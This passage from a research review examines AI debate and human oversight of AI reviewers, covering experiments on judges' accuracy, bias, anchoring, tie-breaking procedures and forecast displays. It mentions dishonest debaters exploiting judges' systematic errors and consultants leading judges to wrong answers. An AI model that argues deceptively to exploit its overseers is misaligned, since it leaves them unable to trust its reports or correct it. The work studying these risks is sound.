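| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Changed a wrong answer to the right one | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Changed a right answer to the wrong one | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Mean confidence before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

Consultancy changed judges' answers more often than debate did, but it changed them from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. It also raised judges' confidence more than debate did. Debate corrected nearly five times as many answers as it made wrong, and the improvement was statistically significant (p = .028).

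The gain of 16 percentage points probably overstates the benefit of debate. The debate group began below 50%, perhaps partly through bad luck, and people who guessed again would have moved back towards 50%. The group's final accuracy of 57.6% has a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 68%, so it is not clearly better than chance. But the judges changed wrong answers far more often than right ones, whereas guessing again would have changed both equally often.

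Two other groups in the project also read debates and answered again before discussing the question with others. Combining all three groups gives a better estimate. Of 324 people, 157 (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) afterwards, a gain of about 10 percentage points (95% interval roughly 5 to 16).

Even so, judges were right much less often than in the experiments with stories, possibly because these debaters did not have to support their claims with verified quotations. In a debate about American policy on supersonic flight, one debater cited Concorde's passenger service while the other denied that anyone had built a reliable supersonic airliner. A judge who had never heard of Concorde had only the debaters' statements to rely on. An overseer of AI reviewers would be better off if each reviewer had to cite lines of code or test results that the overseer could inspect.

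Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit extends beyond the point under debate. Another 89 people read a debate on one aspect of a topic and then answered a question about a different aspect. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as the main debate group, but this was not significantly better than chance. So the evidence that people learned something more general is weak.

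### Judges with different prior beliefs

Judges could undermine debate by siding with the debater they already agree with. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 68 people, half of whom held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o argued in both and could cite sources.

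| Judges' prior beliefs | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% and 71.1% | 63.4% and 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% and 69.0% | 59.3% and 64.3% |

Debate helped mainstream and sceptical judges about equally, raising their accuracy by 6.9 and 7.0 points respectively from before the debate to after it. According to the paper's summary, debate helped mainstream judges most, with an improvement of 15.2 points. But that figure is the gap between their final accuracy after debate and after consultancy, and about half of it arose because consultancy made them less accurate.

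Mainstream judges did badly in consultancy because they often gave up a correct initial answer when the consultant argued against it. They kept it only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptical judges. People who generally trust expert opinion may also trust a confident AI system that cites sources, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

The science and technology debates show a similar pattern. Carro and colleagues first asked people about each topic in general, for example whether anyone has developed a working quantum computer. Among judges in the main debate group with the wrong general belief, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. Among those with the right general belief, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. The first group gained more mainly because more of its judges had started with a wrong specific answer. Of the judges who started with a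 wrong answer, 36% in the first group and 33% in the second corrected it. Debate therefore seems to correct mistakes at about the same rate whatever people believed beforehand, but it does not close the gap between the two groups, and more than half the judges with a wrong general belief still gave a wrong specific answer at the end.

Overseers' beliefs about the AI system matter as well as their beliefs about the question. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied overseers who knew that a language model was usually but not always right. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, could lead them to look for reasons why the model was right again. Each of 192 people answered four questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, giving a probability before and after talking to the model. The model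 answered exactly three of the four correctly. Half the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers, in effect a one-round debate.

On average, people who had not read the two arguments multiplied the odds they gave the model's answer by about 5, while those who had read them multiplied the odds by about 3. Someone who started at 50% would have moved to about 83% without the arguments and 75% with them. Reading the arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but it did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer.

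A mostly reliable AI system is a fairer comparison for everyday oversight than a consultant who is wrong half the time. Debate then has to make overseers better at spotting the system's mistakes without making them reject too many of its correct answers. Giving people more to check may not be enough. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, 106 people spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after seeing a model's answer. They became more confident in that answer even when it was wrong. The model's list of points to check did not improve their accuracy.

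### Juries of several judges

Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues, who warn that dishonest debaters could exploit judges' systematic errors and suggest diverse juries as a possible remedy. To see how juries might perform, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people into groups of three who had read the same debate. The judges never voted together. The researchers combined their answers afterwards, by simple majority or by giving more weight to confident judges. Under confidence weighting, one judge with a confidence of 90 can outvote two with a confidence of 40 each.

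A simple majority vote was right in 43.1% of the 72 groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. A confidence-weighted vote was right in 45.8% before and 65.3% after, the best final accuracy of any procedure that Carro and colleagues tried with people. But there is little evidence that the weighting itself helped, because the weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the simple majority, both before the debate and after it (47 versus 45).

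Most of groups' advantage over individual judges comes from voting. Individuals were right 58.6% of the time after reading a debate. If three independent judges each have that accuracy, their majority is right about 63% of the time. On questions that most judges get wrong, voting makes the group less accurate than its average member.

The make-up of the jury mattered much more than the method of counting votes. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in 86% of groups where most members had started with the right general belief about the topic, but in only 44% of groups where most had started with the wrong one. Shared mistakes limit human juries as well as panels of AI advisors, so an overseer gains less from the votes of two colleagues with the same training and assumptions than from two whose training and assumptions differ.

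Letting judges talk to each other did not improve their accuracy either. In one part of the project, 127 people discussed the debate in small online groups for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Among those with the wrong general belief, accuracy stayed at 48% while average confidence rose from 63 to 68. In another part, 105 people each discussed the question with two AI systems that argued for opposite statements. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

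### Whether the second speaker has an advantage

If debaters take turns over three rounds, the second speaker can reply to all three of the opponent's arguments, but the first can reply to only two because the debate ends after the second speaker's third argument. This gives the second speaker a better chance to win on substance, in addition to any recency effect from having the last word.

Many researchers therefore have both debaters write each round at the same time. Each can then answer the opponent's first two arguments but not the last. The judge still has to read one debater before the other, so Carro and colleagues produced two versions of each of their 100 debates, with the arguments in opposite orders. This stops an order effect from favouring the true or the false statement across the whole experiment, but the order can still sway an individual judge, who reads only one version.

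Researchers may also swap the answers that the debaters defend. Some answers are easier to defend, so without this swap an AI system could look persuasive merely because it was assigned the easier one.

The direct evidence that speaking second helps comes from debates judged by an AI. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four language models debated 145 questions without a correct answer, most of them moral dilemmas. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model, decided who won. Each pair of models held 290 turn-taking debates. If order made no difference, the second speaker would have won about half of them, but in five of the six pairings the second speaker won significantly more.

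Part of that advantage may have come from the positions the models defended. In the turn-taking debates, the first speaker chose a side and the second had to take the other. Before choosing, the first speaker read a description of a judge whose views conflicted with the model's own, and it often picked the side that judge would favour. But the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective, and on a typical question it favoured the same side in about 86% of debates. If it tended to share the debaters' original views, the first speakers were often defending the side it favoured less. A cleaner test would assign the sides at random and change only the speaking order.

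None of the experiments with human judges described here compared turn-taking with simultaneous debate. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous opening statements followed by turns, but they did not test whether speaking second was an advantage. Their analysis of wrong judgments does show how the last argument can mislead a judge. Judges could stop a debate whenever they liked. In 25% of the wrong judgments they had stopped after one round, and in 8% they had stopped immediately after changing their minds, before the other debater could reply. The researchers suggest requiring another round in both situations.

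The German law students showed no order effect, but neither of the sentencing demands they read was written in reply to the other. If one AI reviewer has criticised another's report, the overseer should let the criticised reviewer respond before settling on a figure.

### The judge's confidence as an estimate

Most debate experiments report how often judges choose the right answer, but many also ask judges for a number before and after the debate. That number is the closest these experiments come to an overseer's estimate. As in the panel experiments, it can show shifts that the choice of answer does not.

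A judge's number can serve as an estimate only if it is a probability. Michael and colleagues asked judges how likely each answer was, as did Recchia and colleagues, but Carro and colleagues used a scale on which 0 meant "not at all confident". On a question with two possible answers, someone who is only guessing should give each a probability of 50%, but on this scale they might enter 0, 20 or 50. A rise from 58 to 68 therefore shows that people felt surer, but not how much more likely they thought their answer was.

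A judge's high confidence after a debate is a useful but imperfect sign of accuracy. In the debates without judge questions that Khan and colleagues studied, judgments with a confidence of at least 75% were right 94% of the time. In the science and technology debates, judgments with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time. An overseer who trusted confident judgments equally in both groups would trust those from the science and technology debates far too much.

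Michael and colleagues encouraged honest probabilities with a scoring rule:

score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who stays at 50% and stops at once scores −1. Giving the correct answer 80% scores about −0.3, while giving it only 1% scores −6.6, so the scoring heavily penalizes confident mistakes. In debates between people, judges chose the right answer 84% of the time but averaged −0.89, only a little better than if they had never moved from 50%. They lost points for the extra rounds they requested, and they were overconfident when they gave probabilities above 90%.

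A judge's first estimate could anchor their final one. In the COVID-19 experiment, people who started with a wrong answer corrected it after 62% of debates if their confidence was low and 33% if it was high. Anchoring may explain this difference, but more confident people also often have more evidence, and so should need a stronger argument to change their minds.

A hypothetical example shows why the two numbers alone cannot establish how well overseers respond to a debate. Suppose two overseers put the chance of a serious flaw at 20% and 80%, then read the same debate, whose arguments are strong enough to triple the odds of a flaw. The first overseer's odds should rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%, and the second's from 4:1 to 12:1, or about 92%. Both overseers have then responded perfectly, even though they end up 49 points apart and their final estimates depend on their initial ones.

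Now suppose both overseers are anchored and multiply the odds by only 1.5, ending at about 27% and 86%. A researcher could not tell from those figures, or from the weight of advice, whether the overseers had adjusted their estimates too little or the debate had contained weaker arguments.

A better test would vary the starting number without changing what people know. Recchia and colleagues' second study collected probabilities with a slider. A researcher could randomly start each judge's slider at 20% or 80% and collect a final probability after the debate. A difference between the two groups' average final probabilities would be anchoring, because the starting position contains no information. To test whether stating an initial estimate makes people cling to it, the researcher could ask only half the judges for one. If it does, final probabilities should vary more among the judges who were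 asked, because each would have stayed closer to their own initial estimate.

This kind of anchoring was less likely in the story experiments. In 91% of the sessions run by Michael and colleagues, judges started between 45% and 55%, because they knew nothing about the story. An overseer of software reviews will often have a stronger initial opinion, so those results may overstate how effective debate would be in practice.

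### Debating a quantity

All six projects gave the judge two answers to choose between. Some statements in the science and technology debates contained numbers, such as a forecast of 2,000 to 5,000 quantum computers by 2030, but the judges only had to say which statement was true. These experiments therefore cannot show what estimate a judge would give after one AI system argued for 10% and another for 70%.

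To test how judges combine debaters' numerical estimates, researchers would have to change more than the answer format. In a standard debate, one of the two answers is always correct, so compromise makes no sense. When debaters estimate a quantity, both may be wrong, and a judge who ignores their arguments and averages their figures may do well if the true value lies between them. An experiment would therefore need some cases that favour averaging and others that favour choosing a side. It would also need quantities that researchers can check, such as a count of known defects, so that they could score judges by their distance from the true value.

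The debaters' rewards would need to change too. A debater rewarded for raising the judge's final figure would have a reason to exaggerate. If it could choose its own figure and was rewarded for how close the judge came to it, its safest strategy would be to guess what the judge already believed and argue for that. Assigning each debater a fixed number avoids both problems, but the debaters may have to defend numbers that neither believes.

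An experiment could separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of the arguments by showing some judges only the two numbers, others only the arguments with the numbers removed, and the rest both. Half the judges in each group would see the higher number, or the argument for it, first. Comparing the two orders would show whether primacy or recency effects persist when each number comes with reasons.

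Researchers could instead keep the usual two-answer format and hold a series of debates. The first might be about whether a program has more than 80 defects, and the next about whether it has more than 40 or more than 120, depending on the judge's answer. If the true number is between 0 and 160, four debates would narrow it to a range of 10. But a judge who is right 80% of the time in each debate, independently of the others, would get all four right only 41% of the time.

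The opening question could also anchor judges, because the standard anchoring experiment begins the same way, by asking whether a quantity is above or below a number such as 80. Researchers could randomly assign judges to start at 60 or 100 and measure how far the first threshold pulls the final answer.

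## Ways of collecting and presenting several estimates

An organisation that uses AI reviewers can choose what the overseer sees and when. It can collect human and AI answers separately, ask the overseer for an initial estimate, hold back the numbers until the overseer has read the case, or show several estimates as a range or an average.

### Independent answers with a human tie-breaker

Usually a person sees an AI system's recommendation and then accepts or rejects it. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues compared this with a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. In this procedure, a person and an AI system answer a yes-or-no question without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, also working without AI advice, breaks the tie.

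The researchers reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Doctors had diagnosed skin lesions and colon growths, and other participants had judged reviews, news headlines, deepfake videos and the chance that an offender would be rearrested. The researchers simulated the tie-breaking procedure from these decisions by pairing people who had judged the same case without advice.

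The tie-breaking procedure was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27), although in four datasets the interval for the gain included zero. Four of the datasets also included people who saw the AI's explanations, under 16 conditions. The procedure did better in 11 of these conditions and worse in three. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task on which people working alone were only slightly more accurate than chance.

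Two formulas show where the gain comes from. Let h be the share of cases a person gets right alone, and a the share the AI gets right. When the AI disagrees with a person who sees its advice, let HR (the hit rate) be the share of correct advice the person accepts, and FAR (the false alarm rate) the share of wrong advice the person accepts. Then:

accuracy with a tie-breaker = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

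accuracy with advice = h × a + h × (1 − a) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − h) × a × HR

In both formulas, the first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right, the second covers cases where only the person is right, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right. The formulas assume that errors are independent, that both people are equally accurate, and that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with.

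Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and people accept 60% of correct opposing advice and 30% of wrong opposing advice.

| First person and AI | Share of cases | Final answer right with tie-breaker | Final answer right with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.56 | 100% | 100% |
| Only the person right | 0.14 | 70% | 70% |
| Only the AI right | 0.24 | 70% | 60% |
| Both wrong | 0.06 | 0% | 0% |
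| All cases | 1.00 | 82.6% | 80.2% |

The tie-breaker formula gives 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826, and the advice formula gives 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.144 = 0.802. The whole difference comes from cases where only the AI is right. With these accuracies, showing advice wins when:

0.24 × HR − 0.14 × FAR > 0.126

People who accept 30% of wrong advice would have to accept more than 70% of correct advice, and people who accept 60% of correct advice could accept no more than about 13% of wrong advice. Accepting all advice would not be enough, because people would then only match the AI's accuracy of 80%.

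In the real datasets, when the AI disagreed with people, they accepted its advice in only 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. The AI disagreed with the first person and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. Per 100 cases, using a tie-breaker instead of letting the first person decide therefore gained about 7.8 correct answers and lost about 4.3.

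People might do badly with advice because they are too reluctant to accept it, or because they cannot tell good advice from bad. Berger and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory, which measures the ability to tell them apart as:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Rates of 34% and 20% give a d′ of about 0.43, while the tie-breaker in the example, who in effect accepts 70% and 30%, has a d′ of 1.05. With a d′ of 0.43, people in the example could reach only about 80.4% accuracy even if they were as willing to accept advice as they should be. Encouraging people to trust the AI more would therefore not close the gap.

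The tie-breaking procedure has a serious weakness for oversight, which is that it does worse than advice when the AI is wrong. It was 11.9 points less accurate than advice in those cases, and 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. They would not if mistakes on the cases the AI gets wrong were about three times as harmful as other mistakes, as they may be in a safety review.

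The procedure also needs more people, since a second person had to decide in 20% to 49% of cases. In the worked example the figure is 38%, so 1,000 cases would take 380 extra judgments and yield 24 more correct answers, or about 16 extra judgments per additional correct answer. In the datasets, the number was closer to seven. The researchers did not test whether the same extra effort would have helped as much in the advice procedure, for example through a second opinion whenever someone rejected the AI's answer.

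How much a tie-breaker helps depends on that person's accuracy. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, the least accurate third of people gained 17 points over AI advice when their tie-breaker came from the most accurate third, and even the most accurate third gained 5.6. With a tie-breaker from the least accurate third, all three groups did slightly worse than with AI advice. Scarce experts may therefore be most useful as tie-breakers.

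Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, compared the same procedure with a majority vote of three people. The procedure was up to 10 points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But if people and the AI make nearly identical decisions, the procedure cannot beat both the AI alone and the human majority.

An organisation with two AI reviewers could reverse the procedure and ask a person to decide only when the reviewers disagree. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, the person is right 70% of the time, and all errors are independent, the final answer is right in 86.4% of cases. If the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.56, as Hossain and colleagues found for three leading models, this falls to 82.8%. The reviewers would then agree on a wrong answer in 13% of cases instead of 4%, and no person would check those cases, whereas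 the original procedure has a person judge every case.

Tie-breaking, where a third estimate is sought only if the first two disagree, suits numerical estimates less well, because two different estimates may average to the right figure. If the two errors are independent, equally large on average and follow a bell curve, the gap between the estimates doesn't help predict the error of their average. A third estimate would therefore help just as much when the first two agreed. In practice, a wide gap may still indicate a hard case.

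### Recording an initial estimate

A simpler way to keep some independence is to have the overseer write down an estimate before seeing any advice. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. Of the arrangements tested, predictions were most accurate when people made their own first, then saw an algorithm's and could revise theirs.

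In Noti and Chen's experiment, 1,096 people each made predictions for 50 defendants. The score for each prediction was one minus the squared error. People who never saw the algorithm's prediction averaged 0.719, and those who always saw it after making their own averaged 0.770. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, so people would have scored higher on average by copying it.

Making an initial estimate does not have to make people stubborn, though the main worry is that they will cling to it. Two groups made their own predictions about defendants first. The group that then saw the algorithm's prediction every time accepted it at a rate of only 31%, while the group that saw it only for randomly chosen defendants accepted it at a rate of 68%. Noti and Chen suggest that people may start to discount advice that appears every time.

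The researchers also trained a model to show the algorithm's prediction only when it was likely to improve on the person's. People in that group saw the prediction for 37% of defendants and scored 0.781, the best result of any method that did not use hindsight. An overseer of software reviews could not easily copy this method, because the model was trained on thousands of past predictions with known outcomes.

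Alternatively, one person can make the initial estimate and a second person can combine it with the AI estimates. The second person has no estimate of their own to defend, and people seem to average more readily when they combine other people's estimates. This takes more time, and none of these experiments tested it with AI advisors.

Recording an overseer's initial estimate is useful even if making one leaves the overseer less willing to revise it. Without that record, an organisation cannot tell whether an overseer who enters 60% was persuaded by the AI reviewers or already held that estimate.

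### Seeing the case before the numbers

An overseer could also study the program before seeing the reviewers' numbers, without writing down an estimate. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, tested the effect of this order on 289 people, who answered eight questions, such as how long the Nile is. Before giving an estimate, half saw an anchor and then background information, and the other half saw the background first. The experiment used one anchor per question, so it did not test how people respond to conflicting numbers.

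The researchers measured anchoring by dividing the estimate's distance from the anchor by the true value's distance from the anchor. A lower ratio means stronger anchoring. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came after the background. If the true chance of a flaw were 20% and the anchor 70%, these averages would mean estimates of about 45% and 36%.

The paper reports a difference of 0.52 standard deviations, but its averages and test statistic imply about 0.76 to 0.79. Either way, the anchor clearly had more influence when people saw it before the background, further in time from their estimate, so simple recency does not seem to explain the result. People may have used the anchor to interpret the background, which they could not do when the anchor came afterwards.

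In a second experiment with 175 people, the order mattered more when participants had to remember a six-digit number instead of a two-digit one. It also mattered more for people with a smaller working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it). Showing the evidence first may therefore help most when an overseer is busy.

But the anchors were clearly too high or too low, so any reduction in their influence helped. A good AI reviewer's report may point to a fault that the overseer would otherwise miss. One compromise is to show the reviewers' evidence, such as faulty lines and failed tests, before their percentages. The overseer would lose little useful information, though reading the evidence without a summary takes longer.

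The order of a list can have a similar influence. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) analyses a mathematical model in which an algorithm picks a shortlist and a person chooses from it. If the algorithm and the person are equally accurate and rank the options independently, a shortlist of two gives them a better chance of finding the best option than either would have alone. If the algorithm's ranking influences the person's, the two together do worse. An AI system might therefore do better to list possible causes of a fault in random order.

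### Showing every forecast, a selection, a range or an average

Showing many estimates at once can confuse people, but a summary hides how the estimates differ. *Striking a Balance* (2024) compared several ways of displaying sets of 24 to 44 forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. In the first experiment, 695 people predicted the number of deaths four weeks ahead by clicking on a chart, and marked the range of outcomes they thought possible. The table shows four of the seven displays. Errors and range widths are in pixels. For each display, the last column compares the odds that people's ranges contained the actual outcome with the odds for people who saw every forecast.

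| Display | Average error | Width of range | Relative odds of containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every forecast | 93 | 159 | 1 |
| Eight selected forecasts | 78 | 164 | 1.4 |
| Average with a 95% interval | 96 | 154 | 0.55 |
| Average only | 97 | 90 | 0.18 |

People who saw only the average predicted about as well as those who saw every forecast, but they were far too confident. The ranges they gave were much narrower and contained the actual outcome much less often. Likewise, an overseer who sees only an average of 40% cannot tell whether the reviewers said 38% and 42% or 10% and 70%.

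The eight selected forecasts gave the smallest errors, but the group that saw them took part seven weeks after the others and was younger. A second experiment with 389 people tested the selection and the full set at the same time. The selection's advantage was about 10 pixels and was only just statistically significant (p = .049). That experiment did not test the other summaries in the table.

The researchers sorted all the forecasts into eight groups according to their final values and showed one from each, so a lone outlier got as much space as a large cluster. Suppose that, of ten AI reviewers, eight put the chance of a flaw at 20%, one at 50% and one at 80%. Their average is 29%, but a display with one estimate from each group would show 20%, 50% and 80%, which average 50%. That display would be reasonable if the eight reviewers who said 20% were copies of one system, but misleading if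 they had worked independently.

Showing estimates as a range can mislead people about how the estimates are spread within it. In *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 440 people saw temperature forecasts from climate models and chose the picture that best matched how the forecasts were spread out. Those who saw a shaded range often assumed that most forecasts lay near the middle, even when they did not. When the forecasts were evenly spread, people who saw all 22 as separate lines were 64 percentage points more likely to choose correctly than people who saw a range with an inner band. Part of this advantage may have come from the answer options, which were also drawn as lines.

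If two reviewers give estimates of 10% and 70%, a shaded range could likewise suggest that 40% is the most likely value, although neither reviewer said so. People also tended to treat the edge of whatever they saw as the highest realistic value. In a second experiment, with 796 people, Zou and colleagues drew lines more faintly when they had few neighbours. When the most extreme forecasts were faint, people were less likely to treat them as realistic, although almost everyone could see them. Doing the same with AI reviewers would play down a dissenter even if the majority had all made the same mistake. A designer could instead use faint lines for systems with a poor record.

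People may prefer the least informative displays. Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, showed 200 people COVID-19 forecasts and asked whether deaths would rise or fall over the next two weeks. People trusted a 95% interval most and a single median forecast next, but these displays were among those that produced the fewest correct answers. When several forecasts were shown, trust was lowest for two, rose with the number shown, and levelled off at six to nine. Many people were also unsure after seeing two forecasts. All the forecasts were for the same two weeks in November 2021, when deaths fell, so the accuracy results depend on a single outcome.

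In a further experiment with 800 people, Padilla and colleagues labelled the same interval as 25%, 50%, 95% or 99%. Trust stayed high even with the lower labels, although a 25% interval should miss the outcome three times out of four. An overseer might therefore trust a neat range too much, regardless of its label.

*Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the case of an overseer with two AI reviewers. In two experiments with 500 people each, participants predicted hypothetical events from two or four forecasts. Many averaged the forecasts by eye, while others picked one as the most likely and ignored the rest. Some relied on accidental features of the chart, such as the point where two lines crossed. An overseer who is shown both reviewers' numbers can therefore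 see the disagreement but may not combine them well. Displaying the average next to the individual estimates might help, though the overseer could then anchor on the average.

### A formula or the overseer's judgment

An organisation could avoid some of these problems by combining the estimates with a formula. The order of the estimates doesn't affect their average, and using a formula prevents overseers from sticking to their first estimates. Noti and Chen's participants and the people judging pixels would also have done better if they had copied an accurate machine's estimates instead of combining them with their own.

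One argument against a formula is that the overseer may know something the advisors do not. Berger and colleagues cite work that distinguishes digital data, which AI systems can use, from experience that only people have. For example, an overseer might know that a hospital will run the program on old computers that neither AI reviewer considered. The overseer might also notice that both reviewers examined an outdated version of the program, in which case a formula would wrongly treat their agreement as evidence.

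In one group of Noti and Chen's experiment, people saw the algorithm's prediction only when it was more accurate than their own, and they scored 0.825, higher than the algorithm alone. This result doesn't show that people had something to add, because the researchers used the actual outcomes to decide when to show the prediction. Choosing the better of two predictions in hindsight improves the score even if one of them is the other plus random noise. When the trained model made the choice without hindsight, people scored 0.781, below the algorithm's 0.801. However, these participants had only a short description of each defendant, so they were less likely than an experienced overseer may be to have information the algorithm lacked.

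The usual reply is that the overseer's own estimate can go into the formula. Suppose the AI reviewers estimate 60% and 70%, and the overseer, before seeing their reports, estimates 30%. Equal weights give about 53%. Counting the two reviewers as one, because they share errors, gives 47.5%. A company that blocks releases at 50% or more would block the program under the first weighting and release it under the second.

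This reply works for ordinary differences of opinion, but not when the overseer has exceptional knowledge. Suppose the overseer has made the program fail and puts the chance of a serious flaw at 95%, while both reviewers say 10%. Equal weights give 38%, and the organisation releases the program. A fixed weight reflects the overseer's usual accuracy and doesn't account for what the overseer has just discovered. If the overseer instead finds that both reviewers examined the wrong version, no weighting will correct their estimates, and the organisation should run the reviews again.

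There is therefore a good case for using the formula by default and letting the overseer override it. But overseers might override it whenever they dislike the result, which would bring back the problems the formula was meant to avoid. An organisation could require them to name a specific fact that the formula leaves out, such as a reproduced failure or a wrong file. For each override, it could also record both the formula's figure and the overseer's, and compare them with what later happened. If the overseers' figures were less accurate, the organisation would have a reason to tighten the rule.
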